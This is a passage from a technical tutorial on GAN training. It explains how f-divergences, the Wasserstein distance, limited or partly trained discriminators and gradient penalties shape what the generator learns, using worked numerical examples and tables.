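Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried losses that compare the discriminator's outputs on a real sample x and a generated sample y. Averaging the squared difference over x gives (D(y) − D̄)² plus a constant, where D̄ is the average output on real data (0.549 in the running example). The target D̄ therefore depends on the whole of both distributions and changes as the generator changes. With the log-loss discriminator, all the pairwise losses failed on the spiral, with errors between 1.40 and 1.71.

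A relativistic GAN trains the discriminator on pairs as well. In its basic form, the discriminator maximises

E[log sigmoid(v(x) − v(y))], with x drawn from p and y from q.

This is a log loss for deciding which member of a pair is real. The best score is log u plus any constant, so the discriminator still gives the density ratio up to a constant factor. The maximum is JS(P, Q) − log 2, where P is the distribution of pairs with the real sample first and Q is the distribution of pairs with the generated sample first.

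This is an f-divergence between distributions of pairs, but not between p and q. If we add a third point C to the running example and give it half the mass of both distributions, the probabilities of A and B halve. The density ratio at C is 1, where f is zero, so every f-divergence between p and q falls by half. JS(P, Q) falls from 0.0964 to 0.0494, rather than to half, 0.0482, because C also forms pairs with A and B.

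The relativistic generator minimises the same loss with the roles of x and y swapped. At the optimal discriminator, its loss on a generated sample y is

E_p[log(1 + r(y)u(x))].

This increases with r(y), so each sample still moves towards higher density ratios. But the function depends on the ratios at all the real samples, which change whenever the generator does. Each update therefore follows some f-divergence, but generally a different one from the update before.

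## How does the divergence shape what the generator learns?

The choice of divergence matters when the generator cannot match the data, because it determines which errors remain at the end of training. It also matters when the generated and data distributions are still far apart, because it determines how strongly training adjusts each generated sample. The choice hardly matters once the distributions are close, because all f-divergences have their minimum at q = p and differ near that point only in scale.

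### Near a match, only the scale differs

The comparison of seven divergences on two points already showed this agreement. Shannon expresses it in terms of the generator's weights. If these differ from weights that match the data exactly by a small step ε in the direction v, then

D_f(p, q) ≈ ½ f″(1) ε² vᵀFv,

where the matrix F is the Fisher information, which measures how quickly the generator's distribution changes as its weights change. The function f enters only through the number f″(1), and a different learning rate would have the same effect as changing that number.

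The table uses the running example to show how far this agreement extends. It lists the values of four divergences, all with Shannon's scaling, f″(1) = 1, for different generator shares of A. The correct share is 80%.

| Generator's share of A | KL(p ‖ q) | KL(q ‖ p) | 4 JS(p, q) | 4 KL(m ‖ p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 0.000305 | 0.000309 | 0.000307 | 0.000311 |
| 50% | 0.193 | 0.223 | 0.203 | 0.244 |
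| 1% | 3.186 | 1.540 | 1.587 | 1.492 |

The four values are within 2% of each other when the most common sample makes up 79% of the generator's output. When it makes up only 1%, the largest value is more than twice the smallest, because KL(p ‖ q) heavily penalises a generator that almost never produces that sample.

### Mode-covering and mode-seeking

A mode is a peak of a distribution, such as one kind of image in a varied dataset. A generator too simple to reproduce every mode can either spread out to cover all the data, and so produce some samples that look like none of it, or concentrate on some modes and miss others. The first behaviour is called mode-covering and the second is called mode-seeking.

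KL(p ‖ q) favours mode covering, in which the generator spreads over all the modes of the data. It averages log(p/q) over the data, and this term grows without limit where the generator's density approaches zero. The divergence penalises samples that resemble no data much less. If f includes the linear term that makes f′(1) = 0, then f(0) = 1, so each unit of generator mass placed where there are no data adds exactly 1 to the divergence. KL(q ‖ p) reverses these penalties and favours mode seeking, in which the generator concentrates on some modes and may miss others.

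Shannon and colleagues extend this distinction to other f-divergences by separating two kinds of mismatch. Where the generator puts too much mass (u < 1), the penalty per unit of generator mass is f(u). Where it puts too little (u > 1), the penalty per unit of data mass is f(u)/u. They describe how these penalties grow with two numbers, the tail weights L and R:

- f″(u) is proportional to u^(−L) as u approaches 0;
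- f″(u) is proportional to u^(R − 3) as u goes to infinity.

A larger L penalises gross overproduction more heavily, and a larger R does the same for gross underproduction. Swapping p and q swaps the two weights. Integrating f″ twice shows that f(0) is finite only if L < 2, and that the limit of f(u)/u as u → ∞ is finite only if R < 2. A divergence is therefore bounded exactly when both weights are below 2.

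The next table combines the weights from Shannon et al. and Shannon's single-author paper with the penalties for a thousandfold mismatch, again scaled so that f″(1) = 1. The Jeffreys divergence is the average of the two KL divergences, and the Neyman divergence is the Pearson chi-squared divergence with p and q swapped.

| Divergence | Tail weights (L, R) | Bounded | Penalty at q = 1000p | Penalty at p = 1000q |
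|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(p ‖ q) | 1, 2 | no | 0.99 | 5.91 |
| KL(q ‖ p) | 2, 1 | no | 5.91 | 0.99 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1, 1 | yes | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Squared Hellinger | 3/2, 3/2 | yes | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Jeffreys | 2, 2 | no | 3.45 | 3.45 |
| Triangular discrimination | 0, 0 | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pearson chi-squared | 0, 3 | no | 0.50 | 499 |
| Neyman | 3, 0 | no | 499 | 0.50 |
| Softened reverse KL | 2, 0 | no | 10.45 | 0.61 |
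| Divergence of Poole and colleagues | 2, 0 | no | 7.62 | 0.67 |

Jensen–Shannon and Jeffreys are both symmetric, so neither is mode-covering or mode-seeking, but Jeffreys penalises large mismatches much more. The softened reverse KL, which the non-saturating generator follows, is more asymmetric than reverse KL. At a thousandfold mismatch, it penalises overproduction 17 times as much as underproduction, compared with 6 times for reverse KL.

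Shannon and colleagues suggest that this explains why non-saturating GANs often produce sharp samples with too little variety, but their own check on a large model does not show the effect. They plotted the discriminator's scores on real and generated images for StyleGAN, a 2019 image generator trained with the non-saturating loss and a gradient penalty. The discriminator could usually tell the two apart, but its scores had no heavy tails or separate peaks at extreme values, which strong mode-seeking would produce. The gradient penalty discourages steep changes in the score, so it may have hidden some extreme ratios.

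If the generator's samples lack variety, one suggestion is to use a divergence with a heavier right tail, perhaps one whose right-tail weight R falls from 3/2 to 1 during training. This would encourage variety early and sample quality later.

### One Gaussian, five divergences

The single-Gaussian fits by Nowozin and colleagues, two of which appeared earlier, illustrate these preferences numerically. The target was a mixture of two Gaussians, one with 33% of the mass, mean −1 and standard deviation 0.25, and the other with mean 2 and standard deviation 1.41.

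They calculated the best fit for each divergence and also trained the same generator against a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the best fits, give the density ratio at the narrow peak and at x = −3, where there are almost no data.

| Divergence | Best mean | Best standard deviation | Mean after GAN training | p/q at x = −1 | q/p at x = −3 |
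|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson chi-squared | 0.57 | 1.93 | 0.62 | 3.7 | 102 |
| KL(p ‖ q) | 1.01 | 1.83 | 1.03 | 4.6 | 54 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1.31 | 1.75 | 1.29 | 5.7 | 31 |
| Jeffreys | 1.32 | 1.70 | 1.23 | 5.9 | 26 |
| KL(q ‖ p) | 1.58 | 1.63 | 1.56 | 7.8 | 13 |

From top to bottom, the generator covers the narrow peak less and puts less mass where there are no data. The KL(p ‖ q) fit has the mean and standard deviation of the whole mixture, as maximum likelihood requires for a Gaussian. The reverse KL fit moves towards the broad component. The Pearson divergence has a very heavy right tail, and its fit moves furthest towards the narrow peak, even though this puts about 100 times too much density at x = −3.

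They then froze each trained generator and estimated all five divergences by retraining the discriminator. Each row below is a generator, and each column is the divergence used to test it. Their Jensen–Shannon function is twice the usual one, and their Jeffreys divergence is the sum of the two KL divergences instead of the average.

| Trained with | KL(p ‖ q) | KL(q ‖ p) | Jensen–Shannon | Jeffreys | Pearson |
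|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(p ‖ q) | **0.281** | 0.342 | 0.131 | 0.545 | 0.735 |
| KL(q ‖ p) | 0.352 | **0.241** | 0.123 | 0.579 | 1.397 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.287 | 0.276 | **0.121** | 0.526 | 0.922 |
| Jeffreys | 0.287 | 0.298 | 0.125 | **0.524** | 0.885 |
| Pearson | 0.297 | 0.547 | 0.167 | 0.709 | **0.648** |

Each generator has the lowest value on the divergence it was trained with, but some of the margins are too small to be meaningful. The lowest Jensen–Shannon value that any Gaussian can reach is 0.128, so the estimate of 0.121 is too low by 0.007. That error is larger than the 0.002 difference between the generators trained with Jensen–Shannon and reverse KL.

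The generator trained with Jensen–Shannon is only 2% worse on KL(p ‖ q) than the one trained to minimise it. The differences are much larger between the extremes, reverse KL and Pearson, where training with either one more than doubles the other.

Nowozin and colleagues write that the choice of divergence changes the learned distribution only when the generator is not rich enough to represent the data distribution. This is true at the minimum of each divergence, but training may not reach that minimum even with a rich generator.

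### The push on a generated sample

As the gradient test showed, an optimal discriminator moves each generated sample towards higher density ratios p/q. The push on a sample at x is

u² f″(u) (∇_x log p − ∇_x log q).

The divergence determines only the weight u² f″(u), listed as the speed in the earlier table. With r = q/p, this weight is 1 for KL(q ‖ p), 1/r for KL(p ‖ q), 1/(1 + r) for 2 JS(p, q), and r/(1 + r) for 2 KL(m ‖ p), which is the non-saturating case.

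The tail weights L and R determine how this weight behaves at the extremes. For obviously fake samples, it is proportional to u^(2 − L), so it approaches zero if L < 2, stays constant if L = 2 and grows if L > 2. For samples in regions that the generator rarely reaches, it is proportional to u^(R − 1), so a divergence with R > 1 gives these samples its largest weights.

We can also choose the weight first and derive f from it. *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching* proves (Proposition 1) that every continuous, non-negative function of the density ratio u is the weight of some f-divergence. The proof divides the chosen function by u² and integrates twice to get f.

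Theorem 12 of Welfert and colleagues gives the weights when the discriminator and generator use α-losses with parameters α_D and α_G. If P = u^α_D/(1 + u^α_D) is the optimal discriminator's output, they are

α_D P (1 − P)^(1 − 1/α_G) for the generator loss from V_G, and α_D (1 − P) P^(1 − 1/α_G) for the non-saturating one.

With both parameters equal to 1, these are the weights for 2 JS and 2 KL(m ‖ p). By the same theorem, neither parameter affects the direction of a sample's gradient. The two parameters can still change the direction of the generator's update, because all samples share the same network weights and the update averages their gradients.

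One of their toy examples shows why this average matters. The data are normal with mean 4 and standard deviation 0.5. The generator draws 90% of its samples from a normal distribution with mean 3.9 and the same standard deviation, but the other 10% form a narrow cluster around 1. Under the non-saturating loss, an outlier at 1 gets a push of 12, while a typical sample near 3.9 gets about 0.19. The outliers therefore contribute about seven eighths of the average push. Welfert and colleagues argue that the generator then corrects them but makes its good samples worse, which can make it oscillate around the data. The original zero-sum loss has the opposite problem. Its weight at the outliers is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, so it barely corrects them.

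Welfert and colleagues recommend α_D below 1 to make non-saturating training less sensitive to outliers. In this example, α_D = 0.6 with α_G = 1 lowers both pushes by about 40%, so the outliers dominate as much as before. Raising α_G to 2 stops them from dominating by lowering their push to 0.04, but this leaves them almost stationary. Welfert and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and α_G = 1 worked best in their image experiments.

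### Two distributions far apart

Let the data be normal with mean 0 and the generated samples normal with mean 6, both with standard deviation 1. Then log r = 6x − 18, and its gradient, ∇_x log q − ∇_x log p, is 6 everywhere. The push on each sample is therefore 6 times its weight, and the derivative of the divergence with respect to the generator's mean is 6 times the average weight.

| Divergence followed | Weight at x = 6 | Weight at x = 3 | Weight at x = 0 | Average over generated samples |
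|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(q ‖ p) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 KL(m ‖ p) | 1.000 | 0.5 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.998 |
| 2 JS(p, q) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.002 |
| KL(p ‖ q) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 6.6 × 10⁷ | 1 |

The Jensen–Shannon gradient is about 500 times weaker than the reverse KL gradient. The zero-sum GAN has this vanishing-gradient problem because the Jensen–Shannon divergence is almost at its maximum and therefore nearly flat.

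The two KL divergences both equal 18 in this example and both have a derivative of 6, but they would train the generator very differently. Reverse KL gives every sample the same push. KL(p ‖ q) weights the samples unequally, and half of the average weight comes from samples below 0, which the generator produces about once in a billion draws. In a batch of 1,000 samples, the largest weight is typically about 3, which adds only 0.003 to an average that should be 1. With realistic batches, KL(p ‖ q) therefore gives almost as little gradient as Jensen–Shannon, except for very rare and enormous updates.

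The same problem weakens the mode-covering property of KL(p ‖ q) in a GAN. In another example from Welfert and colleagues, the data have two equal modes at 1 and 4, each with standard deviation 0.3, and the generator produces only the mode at 4. Around 4 the data density is half the generator density, so the optimal discriminator outputs a constant ⅓. ∇_x log q − ∇_x log p is therefore almost zero there, and no choice of weight can give the generator a useful gradient.

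KL(p ‖ q) still has a large derivative, 16.7, with respect to the generator's mean, but that derivative comes from hypothetical samples near the missing mode. The mode is ten standard deviations away, and the generator produces a sample there less than once in 10²³ draws. Maximum likelihood avoids this problem by averaging over the data, half of which lie in the missing mode, but it needs a formula for q.

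### Distributions that do not overlap

The support of a distribution is roughly the region where it can produce samples. If the supports of p and q are disjoint, every f-divergence stays at its largest value however far apart the supports are, as Jensen–Shannon did for the two parallel line segments. Choosing another f therefore cannot help. The weight formula does not apply either, because log p is undefined where there are no data.

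*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* proves that, if the supports are disjoint and compact, a smooth perfect discriminator exists that is constant around every real and generated sample. Its gradient there is zero. The same is true almost everywhere if the supports are low-dimensional surfaces that cross without lining up, which is the typical case, because an arbitrarily small random shift removes any alignment. A bound then covers discriminators that are nearly perfect. If the output and its slope are together within ε of the perfect ones, the gradient of the zero-sum generator is smaller than

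Mε/(1 − ε),

where M bounds how strongly the generated samples respond to the generator's weights. A better discriminator thus makes the gradient smaller.

To test this, the paper trained a convolutional GAN for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy reached 1, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations, and the zero-sum gradient shrank by up to five orders of magnitude within 4,000 iterations. The paper takes the perfect accuracy as a sign that the distributions have no ordinary densities or do not overlap. The accuracy is weaker evidence than that, because a classifier can be right 99.9% of the time on the two Gaussians above, which overlap everywhere. The zero-sum gradient vanishes for those Gaussians too.

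The non-saturating loss did not solve the problem. As the discriminator improved, the generator's gradients grew larger and noisier, which led to worse samples. The paper explains this with a model in which the errors in the discriminator's output and slope are independent Gaussian noise. The generator's update is then a ratio of the two errors, which has infinite variance. The paper acknowledges that independence is too strong an assumption. The model also allows negative discriminator outputs, which a sigmoid cannot produce.

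### Adding noise

Adding random noise to both real and generated samples makes the distributions overlap. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, both densities are positive everywhere, and

∇_x log p − ∇_x log q = (ȳ_p − ȳ_q)/σ².

Here ȳ_p is the average of the original data points that could have produced the noisy sample x, each weighted by the probability that it did, and ȳ_q is the same average for the generated points. Each sample therefore moves towards nearby data and away from other generated samples, and this movement now depends on the distances between them.

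The same calculation applies when the data and the generator's samples lie on two parallel line segments 6 apart, because perpendicular to the segments, the noise turns the two distributions into Gaussians with means 6 apart.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Derivative of 2 JS with respect to the distance | Derivative of KL(q ‖ p) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | undefined |
| 0.5 | 0.00000004 | 24 |
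| 1 | 0.012 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| 18 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

For Jensen–Shannon, the noise must be large enough to span the gap between the segments, but too much noise blurs the difference between them. Reverse KL has a gradient at every noise level, but that gradient grows without limit as the noise shrinks. This may also help explain the growing non-saturating gradients in the experiment above, since the softened reverse KL behaves almost the same way when the distributions are far apart.

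The generator's gradient must pass through the noisy samples. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* warns that the generator can exploit the discriminator's errors on the thin surface of clean outputs if the gradient passes through clean samples instead. Training does not push the discriminator to correct these errors, because noisy samples almost never land exactly on that surface. The paper proposes reducing the noise gradually during training. According to the table, this works for Jensen–Shannon only if the generator closes the gap at least as quickly as the noise shrinks.

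*On Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Training with Noise* (2019) notes that noise has a bad reputation because it blurs samples in maximum-likelihood methods. Those methods add noise to the model but compare it with clean data. With the same Gaussian noise on both the model and the data, the noisy distributions are equal only if the original ones are, so the ideal generator still produces sharp samples. The paper trains the discriminator on both clean and noisy samples and varies the noise distribution, so the generator also has to match the clean data.

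### The Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance W(p, q) is the smallest average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. For the parallel segments, it equals the distance between them, so its derivative with respect to that distance is 1 whether they are 6 apart or 0.01 apart. *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) used this example to motivate replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

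"Wasserstein GAN" proves that the Wasserstein distance W changes continuously with the generator's weights whenever the generator's outputs do, and that this fails for the Jensen–Shannon divergence and both KL divergences. Convergence in W is also the weakest condition of the four. If either KL divergence goes to zero, so does Jensen–Shannon, and if Jensen–Shannon goes to zero, so does W. But W can go to zero while Jensen–Shannon stays at log 2.

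A bound in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* connects W to the noisy divergence. If the noise has total variance V and the noisy samples stay within a ball of diameter C, then

W(p, q) ≤ 2√V + 2C √JS(p_noisy, q_noisy).

Training on noisy samples can lower the second term, but only reducing the noise lowers the first.

A Wasserstein GAN estimates W with a discriminator whose output can change only at a limited rate between points. For the two Gaussians 6 apart, the best such function is a straight line, so every generated sample gets the same gradient, of magnitude 1. Arjovsky and colleagues trained an ordinary discriminator and a Wasserstein one on a similar pair of Gaussians. The ordinary one saturated and gave almost no gradient, while the Wasserstein one became nearly linear. W depends on distances between points as well as on density ratios, so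 it is not an f-divergence, and no classification loss produces it with an unrestricted discriminator.

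## What is minimised when the discriminator is limited or not fully trained?

If the discriminator cannot represent the density ratio, the generator minimises a quantity smaller than the full f-divergence. If the discriminator is also only partly trained, the generator follows the gradient of the discriminator's current function, which may not lower any divergence. Every real GAN has both limitations. They can help, for example by letting the generator learn when its samples do not overlap the data, but they can also make training circle the solution without reaching it.

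### The excess risk of a limited discriminator

Suppose the discriminator must come from a class H, such as all the functions that one network can compute with different weights. Its excess risk ε is the difference between the lowest average loss in H and the Bayes risk. For the f-GAN losses, the theorem of Balsubramani on restricted discriminators becomes

max V over H = D_f(p, q) − 2ε.

The factor of 2 appears because V is −2 times the average loss. The result is a lower bound on the divergence, and 2ε is the average Bregman gap left by the best estimate in H.

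Balsubramani treats ε as a small error that the generator can ignore. But ε depends on q, so the generator can also lower V by choosing a q that the discriminator's function class is less able to distinguish from p. For example, let p be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let q be normal with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. Suppose the discriminator uses the losses for KL(p ‖ q), but its output must be a linear function, T(x) = a + bx. The best choice of a and b gives V = 1/(2σ²), so the generator can lower V by increasing σ.

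| σ | Best V with a straight line | KL(p ‖ q) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.443 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.949 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 1.813 |

At σ = 1 the log-ratio is a straight line, so the discriminator measures the divergence exactly. As σ grows from 2 to 10, V falls towards zero while the KL divergence quadruples.

A zero-sum generator would follow the gradient of V here. The argument for gradient matching compares a fixed discriminator with the best one available, so it holds for any discriminator class H. The generator therefore follows the gradient of the maximum over H. In this example, it could approach the minimum by spreading out its samples without moving their mean.

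### Finite samples and the neural-net distance

Limiting the discriminator also has an advantage. An unlimited one separates any two finite samples of continuous data, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is always log 2. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) made this point in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets* and added that the Wasserstein distance has a similar problem. In high dimensions, a sample stays far from the distribution it was drawn from unless its size grows exponentially with the dimension.

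They proposed measuring only what the discriminator network can detect. For a class F of networks with outputs between 0 and 1, the neural-net distance is

d_F(p, q) = max over D in F of |E_p[D] − E_q[D]|.

The general version applies a function to D, such as a logarithm modified slightly to keep it bounded. If F contained every function, the logarithm would give the Jensen–Shannon divergence again, up to a constant factor.

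The neural-net distance can be estimated from a realistic type of sample because a network with N weights can only compute a limited variety of functions. Arora and colleagues prove that the distance between two samples is, with high probability, within ε of the distance between their distributions if each sample has at least about

N log(N/ε)/ε²

points. (Here ε is the permitted error, and the formula leaves out constants for the range and smoothness of the loss and the network.) The proof checks a finite grid of weight settings fine enough that every network in F is close to one on the grid. The dimension of the data matters only through N.

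By the same theorem, a generator that memorises that many real samples, and produces nothing else, is within ε of the data for every discriminator in F. A small distance therefore does not prove that the generator has learned the distribution, or even that its samples are varied.

For a network with a million weights and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 1.6 billion samples, ignoring constant factors. Few image datasets are that large, so the guarantee rarely applies directly. It also does not establish whether a discriminator would detect a much shorter list.

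### Lipschitz constraints and (f, Γ)-divergences

Another way to limit a discriminator is to restrict how quickly its output can change. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2022) studied such constraints in *(f, Γ)-Divergences*. For a set Γ of permitted discriminators, they define

D_f^Γ(p, q) = max over T in Γ of E_p[T] − E_q[f*(T)].

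This is the f-GAN objective with a restricted maximum, so it is at most D_f(p, q). Since f(1) = 0, the convex conjugate satisfies f*(t) ≥ t, and replacing f*(T) with T can only raise the value. The result is therefore also at most

W_Γ(p, q) = max over T in Γ of E_p[T] − E_q[T].

When Γ contains all L-Lipschitz functions, W_Γ is L times the Wasserstein distance. As Pinto and Birmpa (2026) review in *Lipschitz-Constrained Discriminators in Generative Modeling*, the constrained value approaches the f-divergence as L grows, and the value divided by L approaches the Wasserstein distance as L shrinks to zero. The family interpolates between the two measures in these limits, but its values lie below both D_f and W_Γ.

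The table shows this for KL(p ‖ q) in the running example, with A and B one unit apart.

| L | L × Wasserstein distance | KL(p ‖ q) | Constrained value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.193 | 0.029 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.193 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.193 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.193 | 0.193 |

The best unconstrained outputs at A and B differ by log 4, about 1.386, so raising L above this value does not change the divergence. Pinto and Birmpa computed a similar example in which the data lie on four points and the generator covers those four and two more. The constrained value was 0.370 at L = 1 and matched the KL divergence of 0.405 to eight decimal places from L = 10 upward.

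A second formula explains what the constrained value measures. As Birmpa and Hall (2026), in *Graph-Informed Adversarial Modeling*, state it,

D_f^Γ(p, q) = min over R of W_Γ(p, R) + D_f(R, q).

Reweighting the generator's distribution into an intermediate distribution R adds a penalty equal to the f-divergence, and then moving R onto the data adds a penalty of L per unit of distance. At L = 1 in the running example, the best R produces A 73.1% of the time. Reweighting from 50% to 73.1% adds 0.111, and moving the remaining 6.9% of the mass adds 0.069, for a total of 0.180.

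Reweighting cannot create mass where the generator has none. If the two distributions do not overlap, all the mass has to move, so the constrained value is at least L times the average distance from a data point to the nearest generated point. For two parallel segments 6 apart, the constrained value is exactly 6L for every f. Unlike the f-divergence, it falls steadily as the segments approach each other.

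Pinto and Birmpa also prove that, as L grows, the best constrained discriminators approach the KL discriminator, log u + 1, if the density ratio is bounded and stays away from zero. For finite samples that do not overlap, they prove that the discriminators' outputs instead go to infinity on the data and stay bounded above on the generated samples. This suggests starting training with a small L and relaxing the constraint as the distributions approach each other. Pinto and Birmpa propose this schedule but have not tested whether it improves training.

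The size of Γ also affects generalisation. Husain and colleagues bound the distance between the data distribution and their corrected model, which is the intermediate distribution R in the formula above. With n data points, whose empirical distribution is p̂, and probability at least 1 − δ,

W_Γ(p, R) ≤ D_f^Γ(p̂, q) − D_f(R, q) + Rad_n(Γ) + 2M √(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

Rad_n(Γ) is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well functions in Γ can match random labels of +1 and −1 on n points. A richer class can yield a larger correction D_f(R, q), but it also raises the complexity. M is the largest output of any discriminator in Γ. As written, M is infinite, because the theorem behind the correction lets us add any constant to a discriminator. We can repair the bound by replacing 2M with the largest output range of any single discriminator, since constants cancel in W_Γ.

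A Lipschitz constraint does not guarantee low complexity. In high dimensions, the class of all L-Lipschitz functions is so large that it needs exponentially many samples, as Arora and colleagues found for the Wasserstein distance. The architecture of a real discriminator restricts it further.

### Several small discriminators

If the structure of the data is known, we can limit the discriminator by letting it compare only a few variables at a time. Birmpa and Hall assume that the data follow a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable depends directly only on its parents. They train a separate discriminator for each variable together with its parents, instead of one for all the variables.

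Their main theorem is that, for (f, Γ)-divergences and under a condition on Γ, the lowest global divergence that any generator can reach is at most the lowest average of the local divergences. This is a weak guarantee if the generator is unrestricted, because both minima are then zero, as Birmpa and Hall acknowledge. The theorem also does not imply that a generator with a low local average has a low global divergence. For example, suppose the data are three independent fair coin flips. No variable has parents, so each discriminator examines one coin. A generator that repeats one fair flip three times would have a local divergence of zero for every coin, although its flips are not independent.

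Birmpa and Hall trained a Gaussian generator on data from a network of eight variables, with 13 paired runs per method. Training with local discriminators that matched the graph recovered each variable's dependence on its parents better than training with a single discriminator or with local discriminators that had the wrong parents. The overall fit was about as good as with a single discriminator.

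They also compared training with and without spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input and so approximates a Lipschitz constraint. On simulated paths of a thrown ball, training with the KL objective was unstable without spectral normalisation but stable with it for both kinds of discriminator. The constraint therefore seems to matter more for stability than the graph does.

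### Must a GAN lower a divergence at every step?

Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017) argue in *Many Paths to Equilibrium* that a divergence can describe the end point of GAN training without describing the path to it. The two networks are trained towards a Nash equilibrium, where neither can lower its own loss by changing only its own weights. The equilibrium of the original game minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but training can approach it along many paths, most of which do not lower the divergence at every step.

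An experiment tested this on the example of two parallel lines that had motivated the Wasserstein GAN. The data lay on a line in a higher-dimensional space, and the generator produced points on another line, whose position and direction it could learn. The discriminator had one hidden layer and took five training steps for each of the generator's 200,000. Although the Jensen–Shannon divergence is constant while the lines are apart, the generator moved its line onto the data. In higher dimensions, its fit, averaged over 1,000 runs, was worse than that of the other methods.

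Fedus and colleagues also pointed to two widely separated Gaussians, for which the generator's gradient stays strong even with an optimal discriminator.

All these experiments used the non-saturating loss, but Fedus and colleagues compared the results with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Shannon and colleagues' reply fully resolves the disagreement for the two Gaussians, because the generator follows the softened reverse KL, which is steep there.

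For the parallel lines, however, the softened reverse KL is infinite at every nonzero distance, because m/p is infinite where the generator produces samples and the data have no mass. The generator moved in the right direction because the discriminator was smooth, not because of the choice of f-divergence. A smooth discriminator's output has to change gradually across the gap between the lines, and its slope points towards the data.

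Two other findings still hold after the reply. With 100 discriminator steps per generator step, the non-saturating GAN fitted the lines worse than with 1, 5 or 10. If the discriminator's only purpose were to estimate a divergence, more training should have helped, at least until it overfitted. A penalty on the discriminator's slope, originally designed for estimating the Wasserstein distance, improved non-saturating GANs too, on both the lines and images. Its benefit therefore cannot come only from switching to the Wasserstein distance.

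Shannon and colleagues accept part of this, noting that a discriminator's limited form can make training settle at suboptimal points. Their gradient argument covers the case where the discriminator is retrained almost fully before each generator step, but not the case where the two networks learn at similar speeds.

### A GAN that circles its solution

The simplest example of this is the Dirac-GAN of Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*. Every data point is 0, and every generated sample is the same number θ, the generator's only weight. The discriminator's score is v = ψx, so its only weight ψ is the slope. The original objective becomes

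V = −log 2 − log(1 + e^(ψθ)).

This discriminator can still measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 at θ = 0 and log 2 everywhere else. If θ is not zero, then as ψ grows in magnitude with the opposite sign to θ, the output on the generated sample approaches 0 and V approaches −log 2. If θ = 0, V is −log 4 for every ψ. The supremum of V over ψ is therefore JS − log 4. An unrestricted discriminator would give 2 JS − log 4, but this one always outputs ½ on the data. The divergence has one minimum, at θ = 0, which the generator can reach.

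Now let both networks take very small gradient steps at the same time. With D = 1/(1 + e^(−ψθ)), the discriminator's output on the generated sample,

- θ changes at the rate ψD;
- ψ changes at the rate −θD.

The rate of change of θ² + ψ² is 2θψD − 2ψθD = 0, so the weights circle the solution θ = ψ = 0 at a constant distance.

If training starts at θ = 1 and ψ = 0, the discriminator develops a negative slope, which pushes the sample towards the data at 0. When the sample gets there, ψ has reached −1, its steepest value on the circle, so the sample overshoots. The slope then starts to rise, but it reaches zero only when the sample is at −1. The same then happens in the other direction.

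A divergence that grows with the distance between the sample and the data cannot keep falling throughout this process. The Wasserstein distance, which equals |θ|, falls for half of each circle and rises for the other half.

Training with finite steps also fails to converge. If both networks update simultaneously with learning rate h, each step multiplies θ² + ψ² by 1 + h²D², so the weights spiral outwards. If the networks take turns, the weights keep circling. Mescheder and colleagues found that giving the discriminator a higher learning rate did not make training converge either.

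With the non-saturating loss, the generator's rate becomes ψ(1 − D), and the weights eventually converge to the solution if the steps are infinitely small. But halving the distance to the solution from 0.1 to 0.05 takes about 190 turns around it, and each further halving takes about four times as long as the one before.

A Wasserstein GAN with a fixed number of discriminator steps also fails, because the discriminator's optimal slope jumps between −1 and 1 whenever θ changes sign. A few gradient steps cannot move the slope that far.

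This failure depends on the data having no ordinary density. Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, proved that training converges if it starts near the solution, both distributions have densities, and some further conditions hold. Mescheder and colleagues argue that image data are closer to the Dirac-GAN case because images lie on or near low-dimensional surfaces. Even if the data have a density, concentration near such a surface makes the parameters rotate strongly around the solution, so training may need very small learning rates.

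### What a gradient penalty changes

In the Dirac-GAN, the generator matches the data when θ = 0. The loss is then the same for every ψ, so the discriminator keeps its slope and pushes the sample away again. To flatten the discriminator, Mescheder and colleagues add a penalty on the slope, γψ²/2, to its loss. The rate of change of ψ then becomes −θD − γψ.

Near the solution, D is close to ½, and the eigenvalues of the linearised system describe the motion. The real part gives the rate at which the weights approach the solution, and the imaginary part gives the speed of rotation. With the log loss, they are

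−γ/2 ± ½ √(γ² − 1).

| Penalty γ | Eigenvalues | Motion near the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | circles without approaching |
| 0.2 | −0.1 ± 0.49i | spirals in, halving the distance every 6.9 units of time |
| 1 | −0.5 (twice) | approaches without rotating, eventually halving the distance about every 1.4 units |
| 5 | −0.05 and −4.95 | approaches without rotating, eventually halving the distance every 13.7 units |

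Too strong a penalty slows training because it leaves the discriminator almost flat, which gives the generator little to follow.

The penalty also changes what the generator minimises. If the discriminator fully maximises V minus the penalty, its best slope near the solution is about −θ/(2γ), and the maximum is approximately

−log 4 + θ²/(8γ).

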